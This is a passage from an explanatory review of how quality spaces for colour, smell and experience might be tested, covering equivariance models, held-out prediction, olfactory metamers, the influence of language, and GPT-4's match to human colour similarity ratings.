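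An experimenter could in principle test this by silencing the neurons that respond to blue, then making the other neurons respond to a tomato exactly as they did before. The tomato should then look different if the whole-structure view is right, and the same if the instantiated relations view is right. Clark and Rosenthal disagree in much the same way about whether orange would look different to someone who could no longer see blues and greens.

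Silencing some neurons may alter the activity of others, so the experimenter has to restore the original response. Fleming and Shea compare this to cutting a hole in a sheet of rubber, which moves the remaining points, whereas cutting a hole in a sheet of paper leaves them in place. The experiment tests whether the missing part of the space matters in itself only if the remaining points stay in place, as they do in the paper.

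The result would also bear on theories of what makes a state conscious. *Localist* theories hold that activity within the sensory areas is enough. *Workspace* theories require the brain to broadcast the information widely, and *higher-order* theories require it to monitor or represent its own sensory states. Fleming and Shea divide the last two groups by whether another part of the brain, such as the prefrontal cortex, must represent the full sensory content again. Rosenthal's higher-order theory and Stanislas Dehaene's workspace theory require this, while "lean" versions need only a signal that makes the sensory content available or marks it as reliable.

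| Theory | Could the whole structure matter? | Expected effect of disturbing only the prefrontal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Localist | Yes | None on how colours look |
| Full-content workspace or higher-order | Only if the second representation includes the whole structure | Colours may change in how alike they look |
| Lean workspace or higher-order | Yes | Colours may drop out of consciousness, but keep their similarities |

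Full-content theories also predict that changing the relations in the sensory areas will not affect experience unless the second representation changes too, though it may affect behaviour. Testing this would require controlling both representations at once.

The evidence Fleming and Shea cite is indirect. In the closest experiment, Song and colleagues gave people training meant to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field. The distance between other, untrained points then looked different. This suggests that a local change in connections can affect other parts of felt space, but the training probably also changed the activity those other points produced, as in the rubber sheet. Other studies have found that the prefrontal cortex exaggerates whichever features matter for a task and compresses the rest. This counts against full-content theories if colours look equally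 alike whatever the task, but some judgements of similarity do change with attention and task.

Fleming and Shea suggest starting with animals, in which experimenters can switch particular neurons on and off. They would combine this with behavioural tests of which stimuli an animal treats as similar.

The paper-sheet version of the test has a deeper problem. If the silenced neurons would have been inactive anyway while the person looked at the tomato, the rest of her brain receives the same signals as before, so she will describe the tomato the same way whether or not her experience has changed. She might give different answers when she next compares red with blue, but both views predict that. A test could succeed only if the missing part of the space affected later activity, but a defender of instantiated relations could then attribute the change in experience to that activity.

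### Symmetries of neural activity

*Principal bundle geometry of qualia* takes the match between neural activity and experience as a working hypothesis and asks what would give the activity its structure. Oizumi, Lim and Kanai answer that it comes from symmetries in how the brain responds to changes in a stimulus. A system is *equivariant* if changing the stimulus and then recording the activity gives the same result as recording the activity first and then changing it in a corresponding way:

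*f*(*g* · *x*) = ρ(*g*) · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is a stimulus, *g* a change to it, *f*(*x*) the activity that *x* produces, and ρ(*g*) the corresponding change in activity.

Hue is their clearest case. Suppose that three numbers describe activity relative to its resting level, two for hue and saturation together and one for lightness:

| | Red | Yellow | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid | (2, 0, 5) | (0, 2, 5) | (−2, 0, 5) | (0, −2, 5) |
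| Pale | (1, 0, 5) | (0, 1, 5) | (−1, 0, 5) | (0, −1, 5) |

Changing any colour's hue by a quarter of the circle turns (*x*, *y*, *l*) into (−*y*, *x*, *l*). If smaller changes of hue work in the same way, the vivid colours form a circle of radius 2 and the pale colours a circle of radius 1. Each circle is an *orbit*, the set of all points one can reach from a given point by changing the hue. The orbits are the points of a second space, the *quotient space*, and differ from one another in saturation and lightness. A principal bundle is, roughly, a space that divides into orbits like this, each a copy of the same group of changes.

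According to Oizumi and colleagues, the shape of an orbit comes from the symmetry, so everyone whose brain has that symmetry should have a circle of hues, however their neurons are wired. They say the symmetry doesn't fix distances in the quotient space, so learning can change them and people can differ. This distinction makes sense for their other main example, in which each orbit contains all the positions where someone might see an object, and the quotient space contains the objects themselves. One person may find cats and dogs more alike than another does. The distinction is less convincing for colour, because it implies that the relation between light and dark depends more on learning than the hue circle does, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

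Grey is also a problem because turning the circle by any amount leaves its activity, (0, 0, 5) in the example, unchanged. Its orbit is a single point, but every orbit in a principal bundle must have the same shape as the group. The structure can therefore describe colours only if it leaves out the greys, which lie at the centre of colour space.

Real colours are also too irregular for an exact symmetry. Oizumi and colleagues accept that brains will be equivariant only approximately, and perhaps only for some colours. They propose measuring how far neural activity departs from exact equivariance by changing stimuli systematically and recording how the activity changes. A recent study has estimated this kind of local symmetry from large recordings of cortical neurons. Such measurements could show whether hue has a circular structure in a given brain area, but linking that structure to experience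 would still depend on the working hypothesis that Kleiner questions.

The proposal's most ambitious claim is that differences between the symmetry groups of the senses help explain why the senses feel different. Hue has the group of rotations of a circle, while pitch has the group of shifts along a line. Direction of motion also varies around a circle, so it has the same group as hue, but seeing something move left is nothing like seeing red. Oizumi and colleagues say only that the group constrains the kind of experience. Something else must distinguish colour from direction, and Paßler and Doerig would look for it in how the rest of the brain uses the activity.

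## How could one model be shown to be better than another?

Comparing brain activity with a quality space is useful only if the quality space is right, and even colour has several competing models. Riemannian models treat a large difference between two colours as the sum of the small differences along a path between them. Models with diminishing returns treat it as less than that sum, and quantum-like models allow the order of judgements to affect the result. Each can fit much of the existing data.

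### Why a good fit proves little

With enough dimensions, ordinal scaling can fit any table. If four stimuli are at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, all six distances are equal. Making some edges very slightly longer and others slightly shorter still leaves a tetrahedron, so the six distances can follow any ranking. The same method works for *n* stimuli in *n* − 1 dimensions, so even random answers would produce a map with a stress of zero.

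Treating the ratings as numbers hardly helps, because a researcher may still add the same constant to every rating. If the constant is large enough, the ratios between the dissimilarities are all close to 1, and the dissimilarities fit a slightly distorted version of the same regular figure.

A good fit in few dimensions means more. A three-dimensional map of 58 colours has 174 coordinates, which have to account for 1,653 distances.

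### Predicting answers left out of the fitting

Extra dimensions that only fit random errors don't help a map predict judgements left out of the fitting, because those judgements contain different errors. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses such predictions to choose the number of dimensions for a map of 1,854 objects based on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices.

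*Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception* (Zimnicki and Rogers, 2025) applied the test to individuals, using the experiment in which people compared 58 colours three at a time. Each person's map predicted that person's held-out choices better than other participants' maps did (*p* < 0.0001), and better than CIELAB, the standard colour space from 1976 (*p* < 0.0005). The comparison with other participants is especially convincing because their maps had the same number of dimensions and came from the same method, so extra flexibility cannot explain the difference. The *p*-values mean the advantage is unlikely to be luck, but they don't measure its size.

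Testing individuals is practical because a map doesn't need every comparison. Fifty-eight colours make 30,856 trios, but according to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), the number of choices needed to predict new choices grows only in proportion to *nd* log *n*, where *n* is the number of items and *d* the number of dimensions. For 58 colours in three dimensions, the number needed is about 700 times a constant.

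A score on held-out choices also has to be compared with the best score possible. Suppose someone has to choose between two options and repeats her own choice 80% of the time. If every choice is equally uncertain, she picks her preferred option with a probability *p* that satisfies

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.8,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.89. No model could then predict more than about 89% of her choices. In the laboratory experiment on greys, even the best model predicted only about 66% of held-out answers. Whether that is a good score depends on how consistent the participants were.

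A model can score better on held-out prediction by capturing any stable pattern in a person's answers, including habits that have little to do with how colours look. In the experiment with 58 colours, the participants whose maps had more distinct categories may experience colours in sharper groups, or they may just name each colour to themselves before comparing. Their held-out choices can't distinguish these explanations, because participants who name the colours would do so in those trials too.

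### Agreement between tasks

If a map built from one similarity task predicts the answers in others, it has probably captured more than the way people use a scale, because different tasks usually distort answers in different ways. For example, ratings on a short scale bunch up at its ends, which doesn't happen with odd-one-out choices. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) describes an experiment by Demiralp and colleagues that collected similarity judgements of colours, shapes and sizes with five tasks, including a 5-point rating, a 9-point rating and an odd-one-out choice.

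When tasks disagree, a fair way to test a model is to fix one set of positions and state in advance how the results of each task depend on them. For instance, ratings might depend on the distance between two colours, and thresholds on that distance divided by the noise. If the same positions work for both tasks, the model has passed a real test. A researcher could always give each task its own map instead, on the grounds that each measures something different, but the model would then only summarise the results.

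### Predicting which new stimuli will match

The hardest of these tests is to design two stimuli that have never existed before and predict that people won't be able to tell them apart. A map of 58 colours isn't enough for this, because it doesn't give the position of any other colour. The model also needs a rule that assigns each stimulus a position in the space. Colour science has such a rule, based on the three types of cone, and can therefore produce metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same.

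Ravia, Snitz and colleagues (2020), in *A measure of smell enables the creation of olfactory metamers*, attempted this for smell. They described each molecule by 21 physical and chemical features, and each mixture by the sum of its molecules' features, with more weight for molecules that smell stronger. The distance between mixtures *u* and *v* is the angle between them:

θ = arccos( *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) )

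The team fitted the weighting to one set of 14 mixtures and then tested it on 14 new mixtures made from 44 different molecules. Across pairs of different mixtures, the correlation between the angle and people's similarity ratings was −0.69, compared with −0.38 for an earlier model that left out the strength of each molecule. The angle also predicted how often people in another laboratory's experiment had failed to tell mixtures apart.

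Shared molecules could explain much of this. Mixtures that share many molecules tend to smell alike, and in several of the analyses the number of shared molecules predicted people's answers as well as the angle did. So Ravia and colleagues made 40 pairs of mixtures with no molecules in common. The number of shared molecules was zero for every pair, while the angles ranged from 0.0125 to 0.2 radians. Testing stimuli for which their predictions differ is a good way to compare any two models.

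Earlier experiments had suggested that people have great difficulty distinguishing mixtures within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of each other. Of the 40 new pairs, 24 were that close, and participants as a group failed to distinguish three of them. Two were 0.025 radians apart and one was 0.05 apart. The researchers say they cannot explain why none of the three came from the eight pairs that were only 0.0125 apart, which should have been the hardest to distinguish according to the measure.

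The three worst results out of 24 may also partly reflect chance, so the follow-up experiment matters. The team retested the pair that was 0.05 apart, giving 24 people 32 trials each. Only three people could reliably tell the two mixtures apart, and only barely. By comparison, 18 of the 24 could distinguish the two mirror-image forms of carvone, a pair already known to be similar but distinguishable.

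The measure can therefore find some true olfactory metamers, but falling within the cut-off is far from a guarantee that a pair is metameric. Ravia and colleagues add that such matches become less likely as the number of dimensions increases, so finding any suggests that the quality space for smell has fewer dimensions than researchers had thought.

Predicting every match correctly would still leave most of a quality space untested. Taking the square root of every distance leaves zero distances at zero, so a model with diminishing returns and one without can predict the same matches but different sizes for all the large differences. The experiment also compared each mixture only with its partner, while Clark's stricter definition of sameness would require comparing both mixtures with other smells.

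### Could the structure come from words?

Passing these tests shows that a model predicts people's answers, but those answers may not reflect experience, because people can learn a good deal about colour similarity from language.

The clearest evidence comes from *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (*Psychological Science*, 1992), in which participants ranked the similarities of all pairs of nine hues. When they were given only the names, everyone with any colour vision, including colour-blind people, produced Newton's circle. When they saw the colours themselves, people with normal vision produced the same circle again. The colour-blind participants' circle collapsed along the red–green direction, so colour-blind people can know a structure that they do not see.

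The same result is some evidence that people in experiments with real colours don't just rely on what they know about colour words. If colour-blind people had done so, their judgements of the patches would have produced a full circle, as their judgements of the words did. However, someone who can't tell whether a patch is red or green doesn't know which word to think of, so the result doesn't rule out that people with normal vision rely on words when they look at patches.

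People who have been totally blind from birth know part of this structure. In the 1992 experiment, their rankings all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some overlapped with those of colour-blind people. Marmor (1978) describes an earlier study in which colour names fell into two clusters for blind people, warm and cool, with large differences between individuals. For some other visual words, such as "sparkle" and "glimpse", blind and sighted adults' similarity judgements are virtually indistinguishable, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* cites a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to group them.

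Language models have come closer to the colour judgements of sighted people. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita's team gave two 2023 OpenAI models the text codes that web designers use for colours and asked them to rate the similarity of the same 93 colours that people had rated. The team then aligned the models' ratings with the average ratings of all 426 colour-typical people. For comparison, they also aligned CIELAB and RGB, which describes a colour by the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen.

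| Compared with colour-typical people | Correlation | Colours matched (chance: 1.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 matched this average much better than two groups of 128 people had matched each other (51%), probably because averaging over more people removes more noise. CIELAB's correlation was almost as high as GPT-4's, but hardly any of its colours matched.

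GPT-4 probably didn't just measure distances between the colour codes, since RGB distances matched so few colours. It may have learned the similarities from text, or partly from pictures, since GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5, was also built to handle images. The version given colour patches instead of codes matched slightly fewer colours.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that the models' internal representations of colour descriptions resemble CIELAB most closely in the early and middle layers, and that the resemblance is stronger when the description contains a basic colour word. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites a comparison of sixteen networks by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, in which CLIP, a network that learns from pictures and their captions, most closely matched the fine detail of human colour similarities. Text seems to be a poorer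 guide to other sensory knowledge. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that text-only models' ratings of words matched people's best on features unrelated to the senses or movement.

A system can therefore have the right similarity structure without giving us reason to think it sees colours. Someone who wants to use similarity judgements as evidence about experience can reply that some tasks depend less on words. Two barely distinguishable shades of orange have the same name, so knowing the name doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Fast responses leave little time for naming. Bosten and Franklin cite a 1999 study by Paramei and Cavonius that reconstructed colour spaces from both response times and ratings, for people with and without normal colour vision. Comparing tasks may also help, because language models' similarity structures vary with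 the task, according to work cited in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025).

This reply addresses the influence of language, but it brings back Bosten and Franklin's other objection. The less a task depends on language, the more its results may depend on the eye and early vision. A camera with the right filters and the right amount of noise could reproduce human colour thresholds. So less verbal tasks can rule out language as the source of the structure without showing that experience is the source.

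### Testing Stanley, Yoshimi, and Fekete and Edelman

The proposals for a space of all experience are much harder to test than a map of colours, and for different reasons.

Stanley's cone can fit any table of dissimilarities that obeys the rules for a metric. In the Yoneda argument, the colours' lists of distances were enough to reproduce the original table. Those distances are never negative, and the set of all such lists of non-negative numbers is a closed pointed cone. Adding endless zeros to each list puts it in an infinite-dimensional cone. A table that broke the rules for a metric wouldn't refute Stanley's model either, because his space has no particular distance. Discovering that colour has three dimensions wouldn't refute it, since an infinite-dimensional space can have three-dimensional parts.

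A pleasure and a pain that cancelled and left no experience would count against the cone. But Stanley could say that the two stimuli had interfered with each other before producing any experience, so no experiences had been added. To test the cone, someone must first assume which combinations of stimuli add experiences and which changes multiply them. For example, if "twice as loud" means multiplying by 2, a listener who doubles a tone's loudness and then triples the result should reach the same tone as when she makes it six times as loud in one step. If the two tones differed, either the cone or the assumption about loudness would be wrong. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment to test Stanley's proposal.

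For Yoshimi, the decisive observation would be one person having two different experiences in exactly the same brain state. No scanner can establish that two whole brain states are the same, and if Husserl was right, no conscious brain state ever recurs. Any difference in experience could therefore come from an unmeasured difference in the brain. A usable test needs an assumption about the function from brain states to experiences, at least for one part of the brain. Churchland makes such an assumption when he predicts that an unusual pattern of activity in the colour cells will be accompanied by an experience of impossibly dark colours. If people saw nothing unusual, that would count against his account of colour, but Yoshimi could choose a different function.

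In a later chapter, *The formalism*, Yoshimi adds two rules that are closer to ordinary psychology. What a person expects depends on what she knows, sees and does, and her knowledge changes when an experience fulfils or frustrates an expectation. In the example of the house, a man who has found his white walls orange should be less surprised the next time he walks in. If he remembered the orange walls but was just as surprised every time, that would count against the rules. But the experimenter would need to find out what he knows without relying on how surprised he is. Otherwise she could explain any reaction by attributing a hidden belief to him. If the prediction held, it would support Yoshimi's rules about expectation more than his claim about brains and experiences.

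Fekete and Edelman's theory has come closest to a test, because it specifies what to look for in recordings. A rich experience in a brain whose possible trajectories were very simple would count against it, as would a circle of hues in experience with no corresponding ring in the trajectories. Experiments, including the 2009 study of arousal, have examined the first possibility. Testing the second requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which the theory doesn't provide.

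Moyal and colleagues are reluctant to choose a distance measure for the revised theory in advance. They propose trying several to see which best reflects similarity ratings and just noticeable differences. Using the same ratings to support the theory would then be circular, because the measure was chosen to match them. The remedy is again to predict held-out judgements, preferably of shapes or sounds if the measure was chosen using colours.

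Moyal and colleagues do commit themselves to one claim that existing data can test. They expect similarities to form a structure like a tree, in which crimson is a kind of red and red a kind of colour. In a true tree, if we split any four items into two pairs and add the distances within the pairs, the two largest of the three possible sums are equal. For the square of four hues, the sums are

red–yellow + green–blue = 1 + 1 = 2
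yellow–green + red–blue = 1 + 1 = 2
red–green + yellow–blue = 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.82.

No other sum equals the largest one, so the hues do not form a tree. Moyal and colleagues describe perceptual spaces as "tangled hierarchies", which could allow for a circle. To make the claim testable, they would have to say how much tangling the theory allows.

### Disagreements that no similarity data can settle

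More data can decide between rival models that predict different answers, provided their supporters state their predictions in advance. For example, a Riemannian model and one with diminishing returns predict different error rates for large differences. A symmetric model predicts that the order of two colours won't matter once response bias and adaptation are accounted for.

Other disagreements concern only what a quality is. Suppose that a structuralist and a believer in an intrinsic residue accept the same map of colours, and the same rule for how distances produce judgements. They then give every possible set of answers the same probability. By Bayes's theorem,

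new odds = old odds × P(answers | first view) / P(answers | second view).

The fraction is always 1, so the odds never change, however many judgements people make. Category theory is designed to be neutral in the same way. As Lee-Youngzie and colleagues explain, it leaves out the internal details of its objects and keeps only their relations, so its conclusions apply to anything with the same relations.

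A single dispute can include both kinds of disagreement. If Clark and Rosenthal gave different distances for the same colours, an experimenter could test whose distances better predict which differences look larger to people. But Rosenthal maintains that counting just noticeable differences is the only real measure of similarity. If he kept to this after his distances had failed to predict people's judgements, the dispute would be about what counts as similarity, and more trials would not settle it.
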